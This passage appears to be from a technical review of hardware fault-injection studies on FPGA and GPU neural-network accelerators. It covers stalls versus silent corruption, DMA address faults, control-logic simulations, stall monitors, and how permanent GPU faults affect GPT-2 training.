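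Injecting faults into one module at a time avoids much of this problem. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Systematic Reliability Evaluation of FPGA Implemented CNN Accelerators*, using an accelerator that follows a list of instructions, like the one on the ZC706. A large share of the bit flips in its data mover and instruction scheduler corrupted the whole system, through abnormal interactions with the ARM processor or with other modules. Over 99% of flips in the computing modules reduced accuracy instead. That figure may count only flips that had some effect, since most configuration flips in similar designs have none. The difference between the modules still agrees with the ranking by Xu and colleagues, who are a different research group.

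### Frequent deviations and rare halts

Exceptions can affect a system's reliability more than wrong outputs do, even if wrong outputs are far more common. Suppose that out of 100 runs of YOLO on a faulty accelerator, 70 return an output that differs from the reference and one halts. Many of those 70 differences may be harmless, such as a box drawn one pixel too wide, which few users would notice. The halt loses the entire result and holds up later jobs until someone resets the accelerator. Fault injection experiments can't determine how much more harm a lost answer does than a slightly wrong one.

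Percentages like these also depend on the number of faults in each run, which users can set in Xu and colleagues' software. Suppose that 1% of runs with 16 simultaneous faults halt, and that each fault has the same independent chance *h* of causing a halt. Then (1 − *h*)¹⁶ = 0.99, so *h* is about 0.06%. A chip with one random defect would therefore have about a one in 1,600 chance of halting, rather than one in 100.

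An accelerator's design also affects how often faults cause halts rather than wrong outputs. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Tonfat and colleagues injected configuration faults into several versions of a matrix multiplication circuit. Versions with a lot of control logic mostly timed out, while heavily pipelined versions, in which data flow through a fixed series of steps, mostly produced a single wrong output.

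In *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a simulation study of an accelerator for satellites, most of the harmful faults in the controller led to wrong results rather than hangs. In one example from the paper, a corrupted counter reaches its final value too soon, so the accelerator skips part of the work and then finishes normally. These faults were transient, but a stuck bit in the same counter could have a similar effect.

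### One wrong bit in a DMA address

A single stuck bit in a DMA address can cause either a stall or a wrong output. Suppose, for example, that the board has 1 GiB of main memory, with addresses from 0 to 1,073,741,823, and the DMA unit should write the network's results starting at address 536,870,912, halfway through memory. In binary, that address has a 1 in bit 29 and a 0 in every other bit.

If bit 30 of the address is stuck at 1, it adds 1,073,741,824. The DMA unit then issues a write to address 1,610,612,736, which is an illegal access because the board has no memory there. Depending on the design, the connection to memory returns an error or does not respond. If the accelerator has no way to handle the error, the transfer never completes, the accelerator never sends the "finished" signal, and the host waits until the watchdog expires, even though all the arithmetic may have been correct.

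If bit 24 is stuck at 1 instead, the write lands only 16 MiB past its target. Memory exists at that address, so the transfer completes and the accelerator reports that it has finished. The host then reads the intended address and gets old data, perhaps the scores for the previous photograph. The new scores may also have overwritten another program's data. Bit 29 being stuck at 1 would have no effect, since that bit is already 1.

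A wrong DMA address can damage another program's data only when the DMA unit is writing. If the unit reads from the wrong address, the accelerator computes with the wrong weights or the wrong part of the image, but main memory does not change.

Researchers have measured the stalls and wrong outputs, but they have only inferred that faults silently overwrite other memory. The software from Xu and colleagues saves the network's outputs and a list of faults that caused timeouts. Neither record would show that a write had landed in another program's data. Researchers could check for this by filling the rest of memory with a known pattern before each run and comparing it afterward. Without such a check, these experiments can't show how often a "masked" fault, which leaves the output intact, damages something else.

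### Tests on a commercial accelerator

Several later studies used the Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU), an accelerator that AMD supplies for its FPGAs. Researchers can alter the DPU and observe the effects, but they often have to guess the causes because AMD keeps the design secret.

Gongye and Fei (2024), in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, injected faults into the file that programs the DPU, not into the DPU itself. The file was 5.8 kilobytes long (about 47,000 bits) and contained a compiled network for reading handwritten digits, including instructions, weights, settings and tables of names. They flipped each bit in turn and ran the altered network on a real board with 10,000 test images.

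The board often froze so completely that resetting it by hand would have meant holding down the reset button for ten seconds. Gongye and Fei therefore used a second small computer to monitor the board and reset it through an electronic switch.

About 63.9% of the flips did not affect accuracy, and another 14.9% reduced it slightly. The rest had serious effects: 8.7% made the application fail, 8.1% locked up the system, and 4.5% caused a severe loss of accuracy. In the part of the file that holds weights and biases (constants that the network adds to its sums), only 0.33% of bits had a serious effect, and none of those flips made the application fail or locked up the board. In the three regions of instruction code, 22% to 35% of bits did. These results, from a separate group and a different accelerator, fit the conclusion of Xu and colleagues that instruction memory is one of the main sources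 of exceptions.

Within the code, the lock-ups clustered in the first, third and fourth bytes of certain four-byte instructions. Gongye and Fei think these instructions probably load and save data, and that a damaged address or similar field can corrupt memory badly enough to crash the system. They inferred this from the pattern because they could not decode the secret instruction format, and they did not inspect the memory.

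Other bit flips in the code reduced accuracy without stopping execution. The DPU's instructions contain scaling factors, which reduce each layer's large sums to 8-bit numbers. In one example, flipping the top bit changed a factor from 134 to 6. Most of the layer's outputs were then at the two ends of the 8-bit range, and accuracy fell to that of random guessing. This may help explain why Xu and colleagues also saw accuracy losses from faults in instruction memory.

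The overall percentages are less useful for predicting hardware failures. Tables of names and other bookkeeping sections made up nearly half the file, and many failures there occurred because software could not find an expected name. A defect in the accelerator's instruction memory would not damage those names. The network was also tiny. Gongye and Fei found similar proportions in a 10.1-kilobyte file, but a typical image network has millions of weights and may have a quite different mix of code and data.

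Buccellato and colleagues flipped bits in the configuration memory that defines the DPU's circuits and left the network file intact. They tested each of 14 image-labeling networks with the same 5,000 faults. For each fault, they ran 500 images and compared the labels and confidence scores with those of a fault-free DPU.

On average, 86.07% of the faults changed nothing, mainly because many configuration bits do not control active logic. Another 0.28% changed only confidence scores, 5.92% changed the labels of up to 10% of the images, and 6.61% changed the labels of more than 10%. The remaining 1.12% halted or crashed the device. When the researchers instead altered weights or activations in software, no timeouts occurred.

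The 1.12% timeout figure is a little uncertain, because the same paper's breakdown by circuit type shows no type above 0.7%, and an average can't be higher than all of its parts. The true rate could be somewhat lower, though still above zero.

These two studies of the same commercial accelerator got opposite results on whether faults more often cause exceptions or lost accuracy. In Gongye and Fei's experiment, application failures and lock-ups together were nearly four times as common as severe losses of accuracy. In Buccellato and colleagues' experiment, faults that changed labels were about eleven times as common as timeouts. Neither ratio applies to accelerators in general, and the location of the faults probably explains much of the difference between them. Gongye and Fei damaged instructions and other parts of a program file, while Buccellato and colleagues spread faults over the whole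 DPU, most of which presumably does arithmetic and moves data.

Buccellato and colleagues also found that the mix of outcomes hardly changed from one network to another, whereas Xu and colleagues had found large differences between applications, at least for accuracy. These findings are compatible because all 14 networks on the DPU performed the same task on the same images, while the tasks of the four on the ZC706 ranged from detecting objects to generating pictures.

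In *Reliability Exploration of System-on-Chip with Multi-bit-width Accelerator*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested an FPGA in a neutron beam. The FPGA keeps its configuration in flash memory, which neutrons rarely disturb, so the circuit design stayed intact and errors appeared only in registers and data memories, as they would in a chip with fixed circuits.

The system contained a small processor as well as the accelerator. The processor was the most vulnerable part, so protecting the accelerator alone would leave the system exposed. About 72% of events in the accelerator were tolerable. Cheng and colleagues explain that wrong data in the accelerator produce wrong outputs while the rest of the system keeps running. But a bad value in the accelerator's control registers can send the system into an endless loop or make it stop responding. These faults were transient, but the tests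 with persistent faults showed the same division between data and control.

### What a stall costs in time

A small percentage of stalls can take up a lot of time if recovery is slow. Let *t* be the time for a normal run, *p* the probability that a run stalls, and *R* the extra time needed to notice the stall and restore the system. The expected time per run is

*t* + *pR*.

With *p* = 1% and *R* = 100*t*, the expected time is *t* + 0.01 × 100*t* = 2*t*, so one stall in a hundred runs doubles it. If the system also has to repeat every stalled run, the expected time becomes (*t* + *pR*) / (1 − *p*), or about 2.02*t*.

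The ratio of recovery time *R* to processing time *t* varies a great deal. In the tests by Buccellato and colleagues, reloading the FPGA's configuration took about 9.4 seconds and inference about 0.9 seconds, so *R* was roughly ten times *t*. At their timeout rate of 1.12%, recovery raises the average time per inference from 0.9 to about 1.0 seconds, an increase of 12%. If a system needs 30 milliseconds per photograph and 30 seconds to restart, *R* is 1,000*t*, and a stall rate of only 0.1% doubles the average.

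The formula applies only if each run has an independent chance of stalling. Fault injection experiments create this condition by removing the old faults and injecting new ones. In service, *p* would be the probability that a new fault appears during a run multiplied by the probability that such a fault causes a stall. For bit flips from radiation, the first probability is usually tiny, so *p* is far below 1%.

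The assumption does not hold for permanent faults. If 1,000 chips each have a different set of defects, and 1% of those sets cause a stall whatever the input, about 10 chips will stall on every run and the other 990 will never stall. An average of 2*t* describes none of them. The expected time for the 10 bad chips is infinite, because a reset does not repair the defect. The 1% is then a fraction of chips, and the operator needs to find those chips quickly and take them out of service.

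FPGAs are a partial exception because reloading the configuration corrects a flipped configuration bit, which would otherwise persist indefinitely. If an FPGA has a physical defect, reloading the same configuration puts the same circuit back on the damaged spot.

### The same fault with different inputs

Some faulty chips may stall only on certain inputs. To look for them, researchers can keep the fault fixed and change the input. The software from Xu and colleagues allows this because it lets testers set the random seed for the faults separately from the range of inputs. A stall is input-independent if it occurs on every input, and depends at least partly on the data if it occurs on only some.

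Buccellato and colleagues have already done a large-scale test of this kind for wrong labels, running every fault with the same 500 images. Nearly half of the faults that changed any labels changed 50 or fewer. A short test can easily miss such a fault. For example, a check with 10 random images has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that changes the labels of 5 images in 500.

They recorded a halt or a crash as a single outcome for the fault and did not report whether the device would have completed the run with a different image, so their results are less informative about stalls.

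Most stalls should occur regardless of the input, because a typical accelerator processes every photograph of the same size with the same instructions, addresses and number of steps. A stuck address bit that blocks the transfer of one photograph's scores will block the next one's too. Sotiropoulos and colleagues used random input data in their tests for a similar reason, since the failures they were looking for come from control signals and not from the data.

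The reasoning is weaker for some designs. An accelerator may skip multiplications by zero, which makes the timing depend on the image. An object detector may process three boxes for one photograph and 50 for another, so a stuck high bit in the box counter might matter only in a crowded scene. Delay faults can also depend on the data, because some combinations of numbers use slower paths through the circuit.

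If a chip stalls on a fraction *q* of inputs, its average time per input is *t* + *qR*, the same formula as before with *q* in place of *p*. But repeating a stalled run no longer helps, because the same photograph activates the same defect on the same chip. A program that automatically retries after every timeout could reset the accelerator forever. The program would have to skip that photograph or send it to another chip.

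## Circuit simulations of faults in control logic

Experiments on real boards can show that a fault stopped the system, but they often can't show how. In a circuit simulation, researchers can put a fault on any signal and follow its effects through the logic. Simulation is extremely slow, so these studies simulate only part of a chip, very short runs, or both.

### How a GPU carries out an instruction

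A GPU program runs as thousands of threads. Each thread is a copy of the same program that works on its own data, for example on one output number of a layer. The GPU handles threads in groups of 32, called warps, and all the threads in a warp carry out the same instruction together. The work takes place in streaming multiprocessors (SMs), of which a large GPU has dozens. An SM contains two to four partitions, each with its own arithmetic units and three units that control them:

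- The warp scheduler keeps track of the warps, selects the one that runs next, and switches threads on or off.
- The fetch unit reads the next instruction for that warp.
- The decoder splits the instruction into fields and sets the signals that select the operation, the registers (small stores for the numbers in use) and the memory.

A broken multiplier usually affects one thread in a warp, but a fault in a control unit can affect all 32 threads and other warps in the same partition.

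Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues studied faults in these three units in *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management* (2023). In their GPU model, the control units together take up about 4% as much area as the 32 floating-point units in the same partition. But every instruction uses the control units, while only 10% to 40% of instructions use a floating-point unit. The researchers expect this constant use to age the control units faster.

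### From a stuck signal to a wrong instruction

In the first of the study's two steps, the researchers ran 14 small programs on a simulated GPU and recorded more than 25,200 instructions passing through the control units. They then simulated each control unit gate by gate, with one signal stuck at 0 or 1, and compared its outputs with those of a fault-free unit. To save time, they simulated the rest of the GPU in less detail, at register level.

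The reported total of about 583,000 injected faults counts each location once per program. The three units had 50,044 distinct fault locations, and the table shows the outcomes for these locations.

| Outcome | Warp scheduler | Fetch unit | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction error | 30.5% | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| Hardware hang | 3.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Masked inside the unit | 30.0% | 24.5% | 22.2% |
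| Never activated | 35.9% | 26.9% | 26.0% |
| Number of fault locations | 29,850 | 9,320 | 10,874 |

Only a few percent of the faults hung the hardware directly, mostly through signals that control the order of steps or synchronize units. Far more faults changed an instruction.

In a simplified example, the code for "shift left" is 0100 and the code for "shift right" is 0101. If a fault in the fetch unit leaves the last bit stuck at 1, every left shift becomes a right shift. Right shifts still work because their last bit is already 1.

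GPU programs often use a left shift by two places to turn a thread's index into a memory address. This multiplies the index by 4, because a 32-bit value takes up four bytes. Thread 20 should read from byte 80, but with the fault, its index is divided by 4 instead, which gives address 5. A four-byte value can't start at byte 5, so the GPU reports an illegal access and stops the program. Thread 16 should read from byte 64 but gets address 4. That address is legal and belongs to thread 1, so thread 16 carries on with the wrong value.

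In a warp with threads 0 to 31, the fault gives one thread the right address, seven threads a wrong but legal address, and 24 threads an illegal one. A single illegal access stops the program, so the fault can cause silent corruption but is unlikely to do so here.

(Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues illustrate the same change with real instruction codes, which differ in two bits. One stuck wire in the instruction word could not turn one of those codes into the other, but a stuck signal deeper in the logic might change both bits.)

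The researchers sorted the instruction errors into 13 kinds in four groups. In the table, a thread block is a set of warps that the GPU assigns to an SM together.

| Group | Kinds of error |
|---|---|
| Operation | Wrong but valid operation; invalid operation; wrong register; register outside the thread's range; wrong constant |
| Control flow | Wrong result of a condition, so that a thread takes the wrong path |
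| Parallel management | Wrong addresses for a warp's shared resources; wrong threads active; wrong warps active; wrong thread blocks active |
| Resource management | Wrong arithmetic lane active; wrong memory for reading; wrong memory for writing |

Up to 14.9% of scheduler faults caused different kinds of error depending on the instruction, and some faults caused two or more errors at once.

### Replaying the errors on a real GPU

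In the second step, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues imitated these errors in software on an ordinary Nvidia graphics card. Their tool inserts code around each instruction that the fault would affect. To imitate a result that goes to the wrong register, for example, the code saves the contents of the correct register, lets the instruction run, copies the result to the wrong register and restores the saved contents. To imitate a skipped thread, it gives that thread another thread's number. The tool repeats the change throughout the program because the fault is permanent.

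The researchers injected 1,000 errors of each of 11 kinds into each of 15 programs, including LeNet and the object detector YOLOv3, for a total of 165,000 injections. They did not replay invalid operations, which always stop the program, or wrong addresses for shared resources, whose effects the other kinds already cover.

On average, 84.2% of the errors stopped the program or changed its output. For LeNet and YOLOv3, the share was close to 100% for most kinds of error. The researchers point out that permanent faults are harder to mask than transient ones because the damaged part never recovers.

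Operation errors usually stopped the program. On average, a wrong operation did so 87% of the time, a wrong register 90%, a register outside the thread's range 95% and a wrong constant 92%. Nearly all of these failures came from illegal addresses or instructions, as in the shift example.

Errors in managing threads were more often silent. Wrong active threads corrupted the output without an error signal in 61% of cases, and wrong active warps did so in 54%. Suppose a program adds two lists of numbers, with one thread for each position. If a fault gives thread 0 the number 8, the GPU computes position 8 twice and never computes position 0. Every address is legal, so the program finishes normally despite the missing result.

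Errors that affected a whole thread block caused crashes or hangs 57% of the time and silent corruption 34% of the time. But the outcome depended heavily on the program's structure. In two programs with many independent thread blocks, 97% and 98% of these errors caused silent corruption. An error in writing to shared memory, a small memory that threads use to exchange data, had no effect on programs that never use it.

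Combining the two steps, the researchers conclude that fetch faults cause crashes or hangs in over 90% of cases. They put the figure at about 70% for decoder faults, with silent data corruption in another 20%, while scheduler faults more often corrupt data silently. The fetch figure may be a little high, because about 67% of the fetch unit's errors were operation errors and much of the rest were parallel-management errors, which stop programs less often.

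These percentages apply only to faults that caused an instruction error. In the decoder, 49.3% of fault locations caused one. About 35% of all decoder faults would therefore stop the program through a bad instruction, and about 10% would silently corrupt its output. Another 2.5% hang the hardware directly.

The results differ from those for *Safe-NEureka*, where harmful faults in the controller mostly caused wrong outputs. This is probably because a corrupted GPU instruction often produces an address that the hardware rejects, whereas a corrupted counter in a simpler accelerator can end a loop early without triggering a hardware error.

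### The cost of simulating every gate

The researchers used two steps because a gate-level simulation of the complete GPU takes about 14.5 hours for one fault in one program. To test every fault location in all 15 programs, they would have needed

14.5 hours × 50,044 × 15 ≈ 10.9 million hours,

or about 1,242 years on their server. The two-step method took 502.8 hours: 20.5 to record the instructions, 178.1 for the gate-level simulation, 4.2 to analyze the errors and about 300 to replay them.

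The comparison somewhat overstates the faster method's speed advantage, because the replay used only a sample of errors while the estimate for full simulation covers every fault. Full simulation would still be impractical with only 1,000 faults per program, since it would take about 25 years.

Other researchers have reduced the computation that simulation requires. Tonetto and colleagues simulated only the arithmetic array, which leaves out most of the control logic. Tyagi and colleagues took error patterns from register-level simulations and used them in training experiments.

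The two-step method gains speed but loses some realism. The gate-level model, FlexGripPlus, is an open design that follows the instruction set of Nvidia's old G80 chips. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of errors may depend on this design, although they expect faults to behave similarly in newer GPUs. In the replay, they injected one kind of error at a time, into only one partition of one SM. They also left out the units that move data between the GPU and its host, so the study provides little evidence about DMA faults.

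### The same question on a modern GPU

A later study by a team mostly from Nvidia avoided the main limitation of the earlier work, its old design. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) injected stuck-at faults into a gate-level model of a modern data-center GPU. They ran 63 small test programs, each built around one operation such as addition or matrix multiplication. The work took over three million simulator hours, or about 340 years on a single simulator. Even so, they had to reduce the GPU to two SMs, and they did not run a complete neural network.

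The study found about 28,000 crashes, hangs and other detected errors, and about 25,000 cases of silent corruption. A run counted as a hang only if it took more than twice the normal time, so the study does not measure smaller delays.

The hardware often detected control faults. Those that escaped detection often corrupted 20% to 75% of an SM's output, because one control unit handles many tasks. Faults in the arithmetic units typically corrupted a smaller share, but these units take up most of the area and so contain most of the possible fault locations.

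Across all units, 50.68% of the values corrupted by control faults were zeros. The output memory starts out filled with zeros, which remain if a fault cancels an operation or sends its result elsewhere. Infinities and "not a number" codes, which software can easily check for, made up only 1.01% of the corrupted values. The share of faulty runs that such a check would catch may be different from 1%, since one run can contain millions of corrupted values, but the check would miss any run in which all the wrong values look normal. Zeros are especially easy to miss in a neural network because many layers produce them routinely.

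The study supports the earlier finding that control faults can cause both crashes and extensive silent corruption. It cannot confirm the percentages for the fetch unit, decoder and scheduler, because Tung and colleagues group the control circuits differently and do not give a crash rate for each group. They also filtered out faults that their test programs could not reach, so the outcomes do not apply directly to a defect at a random location. For one typical program, the filtering cut the list from 6,925 locations to 1,507.

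### Arithmetic that does the work of control

Later work on neural networks shows that a GPU also depends on ordinary integer arithmetic for control. Programs use it to calculate thread numbers and addresses, so a faulty integer adder can stop a network even if the scheduler, fetch unit and decoder have no faults.

In *A Multi-level Approach to Evaluate the Impact of GPU Permanent Faults* (2022), Rodriguez Condia, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues simulated a GPU's arithmetic units gate by gate and replayed the errors on a real GPU running LeNet. Of the faults that changed the result of an integer instruction, 81.8% to 97.5% stopped the network, depending on the instruction. Most faults in the floating-point units had little or no effect on the output, and at most 15.5% changed the predicted label.

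The 97.5% figure is for integer addition. With the numbers that LeNet uses, only 4.8% of the faults in the integer unit changed the result of an addition. Another program might activate more of the faults.

This version of the method also needed a lot of storage and computing time. For each fault, the researchers stored a table of the errors it caused with different inputs, and one table had 913,752 entries. The gate-level step took up to 1,180 hours for a very small network, although they estimated a full simulation would have taken more than 10,000 days.

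To test larger networks, three members of the group, Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and Sonza Reorda, dropped the gate-level step. In *Effective Fault Effects Evaluation for Permanent Faults in GPUs executing DNNs* (2025), they put stuck bits directly in registers and at the inputs and outputs of arithmetic units. They tested over 160,000 faults in ten networks in about 309 hours. This method shows which parts of a GPU can stop a network, but not how a defect inside a unit affects its outputs.

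| Location of the fault | Share of faults that caused a crash or hang |
|---|---|
| Predicate registers | Over 60%, but about 20% for LeNet |
| General registers | 32% to 55% |
| Integer unit | Over 40% |
| Floating-point unit | None |
| Tensor core | None |

A predicate register holds the result of a comparison, such as whether a thread's number is below 1,000, which determines whether the thread runs certain instructions. If the register is stuck, the thread may do work it should have skipped and read past the end of its data. Tensor cores, which multiply small matrices, only process the network's numbers, so their faults corrupt results without stopping the program.

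The position of the stuck bit in an integer unit often determines the type of failure. A stuck high-order bit usually moves an address outside the program's legal memory, and the GPU stops. A stuck low-order bit tends to move the address to a nearby legal one, and the program continues with wrong data. Faults in the four lowest bits reduced accuracy by 20% to 30% on average, relative to fault-free accuracy. In floating-point numbers, by contrast, faults in high-order bits cause the largest losses of accuracy.

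Faults in the high-order integer bits mostly stop the GPU, but the accuracy figures exclude every run that crashed or hung, so these bits look fairly harmless in a chart of lost accuracy.

Small test networks may also understate how often faults crash a program. LeNet, which had a low crash rate for faults in predicate registers, used only four of the eight predicate registers and far fewer threads than the larger networks. In the three versions of YOLOv3 in the study, more than 95% of faults of the same kind stopped the program.

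In tests of single layers with faulty registers, crashes and hangs were about 20 percentage points more common on a Jetson Nano, a small board whose GPU has one SM, than on a graphics card with 38 SMs. All the work on the Nano passes through the damaged SM, while most of the work on the larger card runs on other SMs. A small GPU in a robot or a camera may therefore be more likely to stop because of a single defect than a large one in a data center.

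### Detecting a stall where it starts

All these GPU studies record whether a program stopped, but not how long the hardware had been stuck before the stall could be detected. Sotiropoulos and colleagues measured this delay in July 2026, using a neural network at the Belle II particle physics experiment in Japan. The network is part of a trigger, an electronic filter that selects in real time which collisions to record. It runs on an FPGA and has to meet a fixed deadline, so the experiment can lose data if the network stalls.

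The researchers simulated the complete design at register level. Its four stages prepare the sensor data, run the network, select the results and pack them for transmission. Data take 1,846 nanoseconds to pass through all four. During each run, the researchers flipped random bits, and each flipped bit stayed wrong until the circuit next wrote to it. They injected 1,442,840 flips across all runs.

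Sotiropoulos and colleagues looked for three types of failure rather than checking whether the network gave the right answer. In a deadlock, some part of the design stops making progress. In a timeout, the run does not finish within the expected time. In a packet-integrity violation, data arrive in a form that the next system can't read. They rank this last type between silent corruption and a crash in severity.

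The existing checks covered only part of the design. A watchdog checked for deadlocks in the network stage, and a checker at the final output tested for unreadable packets. With faults spread over all four stages, 46% of runs ended in a deadlock that the watchdog detected, 43% in an unreadable packet and 11% in a timeout. Almost no run passed, but a typical run contained dozens of flips, so these figures do not show how likely a single flip is to cause a failure.

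For a wrong number, checking the final output is enough, because an internal error does no harm unless it gets there. A stalled system, on the other hand, has already failed when its data stop moving, and an observer at the output may notice only much later. If the stall begins at time *t* and detection takes a further time *d*, the recorded time to failure is

*t* + *d*.

If the first stage stops after 30 microseconds and the output checks detect the problem after 142, the recorded survival time is 142 microseconds, although the design did no useful work for the last 112. The same bias affects any experiment monitored only from the host, including that of Xu and colleagues.

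Sotiropoulos and colleagues therefore analyzed the same runs again using monitors on four connections, most of them between stages. Each monitor detects only the signals that accompany a transfer, so it does not need to interpret the data. In a healthy run, a transfer occurs about every 125 nanoseconds. The researchers counted a deadlock if no transfer occurred on a connection for more than 2,000 nanoseconds, or about 16 normal transfers. A shorter limit would detect stalls sooner but could raise false alarms when one stage briefly waits for another.

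The table shows the average time to failure when they injected faults at the same rate into the whole design or into one stage.

| Location of the faults | Existing checks | With monitors | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole design | 110.4 µs | 44.1 µs | 60.0% |
| Data preparation | 142.0 µs | 30.3 µs | 78.7% |
| Neural network | 102.6 µs | 46.8 µs | 54.4% |
| Selection of results | 147.5 µs | 59.5 µs | 59.7% |
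| Packing and transmission | 108.8 µs | 108.8 µs | 0% |

The monitors lowered the estimated time to failure by at most 78.7%. In that case, the estimate from the existing checks was 4.7 times as long as the estimate with monitors. The last stage showed no improvement because all four monitors came before it. A fifth monitor at the final output would cover that stage, but it would respond more slowly because packets leave less often than data move between stages.

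With monitors, the results for the whole design no longer included timeouts. Most of the earlier timeouts had been deadlocks that the existing checks could not identify. However, a monitor does not always identify the faulty stage, because if the stage that selects results stops accepting data, the network stage before it soon has to stop too. When the researchers injected faults only into the selection stage, the monitor at the network's output flagged the deadlock in 33% of runs.

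The monitors existed only in the simulation. The researchers propose a hardware version that would run alongside the accelerator without delaying the data.

### From flipped bits to permanent defects

The researchers use the times in the table to compare the stages with one another. The times do not predict how often the real trigger will fail, because the flips arrived several orders of magnitude faster than radiation would cause them. The researchers chose this rate because testing every signal with one fault per run would have taken about 488 days, even with many simulations in parallel. The times are even less suitable as predictions for a chip with a permanent defect.

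Permanent faults may also change how the stages compare, because rewriting a register every few nanoseconds soon removes a flipped bit but does not fix a stuck one. The same applies to registers that a controller clears between phases of a job, as in *Safe-NEureka*.

The argument for monitors does carry over to permanent faults. A monitor measures how long a connection has gone without a transfer, so it can detect a blockage whether the cause is a passing disturbance or a broken wire. A permanent fault may block the first transfer of a job, so the monitor would have to start timing when the job starts. Setting the time limit would also take more care on a GPU than in a trigger with a steady flow of data, because the gaps between transfers on a GPU can vary widely from one program to another.

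Permanent faults also require a different response to an alarm. Sotiropoulos and colleagues expect that a reset would usually restore the trigger after a deadlock, but a reset can't repair a permanent fault. If a system recorded which monitor raised each alarm, repeated stalls at the same connection would suggest a permanent fault, and the operator could replace the chip instead of resetting it again.

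## Training language models on faulty chips

Training changes a network's weights at every step, so a wrong calculation on a faulty chip can still affect the network after engineers move the job to a healthy chip. During inference, the weights do not change. If a faulty chip mislabels one photograph, the mistake does not carry over to the next, although the defect may cause a new one.

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model gives every possible next token a probability. The software then calculates the loss, which is high if the correct token received a low probability. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and calculates gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a given number changed slightly. Each layer has gradients for its weights and gradients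 for its inputs, and the input gradients go on to the layer before it. Finally, an optimizer adjusts the weights. In the simplest version,

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

With a learning rate of 0.001, a fault that adds 0.01 to one weight's gradient shifts that weight by 0.00001. If a permanent fault adds the same error at each of 10,000 steps, the shifts add up to 0.1. Errors of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel and typically leave a shift of about 0.001, because the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. Later gradients push a displaced weight part of the way back, so the real shift would usually be smaller.

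Training can probably tolerate some errors because it is already noisy, with each step using a different sample of text. Most training software also clips the gradients, scaling them all down when their combined size exceeds a limit, and large jobs average the gradients from many GPUs. Tyagi and colleagues accept these arguments for an occasional transient fault but doubt they hold for a defect that returns throughout training.

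### Replaying hardware errors during training

Tyagi and colleagues simulated Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU, at register level. They put stuck-at faults in its arithmetic units, registers and caches, in proportion to each unit's area, and recorded over 6,000 error signatures. A signature describes which values go wrong, by how much, and in which bits. For example, a fault in a tensor core corrupted 3 by 3 patches of values, always in the same bit, while a fault in a cache line corrupted an entire row of a matrix.

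The researchers then replayed these signatures in software while training the 124-million-weight and 355-million-weight versions of GPT-2, an older language model. They completed 7,664 training runs, each on 16 healthy H100s, one of which the software treated as faulty.

In each run, the fault appeared at a chosen step and then had a fixed chance of causing an error at every later step. A chance of 1 represents a defect that always causes errors, and 0.001 represents an intermittent one. The software picked a different layer and part of the calculation each time. This is reasonable for a fixed defect, because every layer runs on the same circuits.

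The experiment excluded faults that the hardware masked, corrected or detected. It therefore has no GPU hangs, and a "crash" in its results means that training failed to produce a usable model.

The main measure of quality was perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average loss).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and lower perplexity is better. The smaller model reached a perplexity of 28.54 without faults. Fault-free runs differed by up to 1%, so the researchers counted a result as changed only if it differed by more than 1%.

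They repeated the experiment in three number formats. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits per number, and FP8 uses 8. The formats divide these bits differently between the exponent, which sets a number's scale, and the fraction, which sets its precision. All three have a code for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined calculation such as infinity minus infinity. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single NaN can spread through the whole network.

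### From brief spikes to silent drift

Tyagi and colleagues found four patterns of failure:

- In spike-and-recover, an occasional NaN makes the loss jump, but training soon returns to its normal course.
- In spike-and-degrade, NaNs appear so often that training can't recover, and the loss keeps rising.
- In silent degradation, no NaN appears, but the loss settles above its normal level.
- In gradual drift, the loss looks normal while the weights move steadily away from those of a fault-free run.

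The patterns with spikes differ partly because of a standard safeguard. Very small gradients would round to zero in a 16-bit format, so the software multiplies the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divides the gradients by it afterward. If it finds a NaN or an infinity, it skips the update and halves the factor. An occasional skipped update does little harm, but ten in a row make the factor 1,024 times smaller, and small gradients start rounding to zero again.

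A test that injects a single fault would reveal only spike-and-recover, which can make training look more robust than it is.

Across both models and all formats, 57% to 76% of runs ended within 1% of the fault-free perplexity. The table shows the smaller model's results. Its second column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Number format | Within 1% of normal | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
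|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | about 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | about 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | about 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

These percentages depend on the error rates the researchers tested, so they do not predict how many defective GPUs would ruin a real training run. Errors in up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, which began to worsen at about 5%. Even with an error at every step, the median perplexity in FP16 was 28.58, almost exactly normal. But the 95th percentile was 192.4, so a few models finished training but performed very poorly.

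Faults that began early in training did more damage than later ones. At the same error rate, errors in forward results or input gradients crashed up to about 60% of runs, while errors in weight gradients usually did little harm. The researchers attribute this difference to the optimizer, which smooths weight gradients over several steps, and to averaging across 16 GPUs, which divides one GPU's error by 16. Averaging probably explains only part of the difference, because when GPUs share only their gradients, it also dilutes the effects of a forward error. But a forward error first passes through all the later layers and can corrupt many gradients on the way, and if any of those gradients becomes NaN, its average across GPUs is NaN too.

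After training, the researchers tested versions of the larger model, trained in BF16, on the Children's Book Test, which asks for a missing word in a passage, and the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Models from the spike-and-recover and gradual-drift groups scored lower than fault-free models on both tests, even though their perplexity was almost normal. Small differences in score may not be caused by the faults, since two fault-free training runs can also produce models with different scores.

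The models were tiny by current standards, since the largest models in use have hundreds of billions of weights or more. With FP16, 11.0% of the smaller model's runs finished with changed perplexity, compared with 13.8% of the larger model's. Silent damage may become more common as models grow, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. Each run had only one fault, so the results do not cover a cluster with several bad GPUs.

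### Number formats and crashed runs

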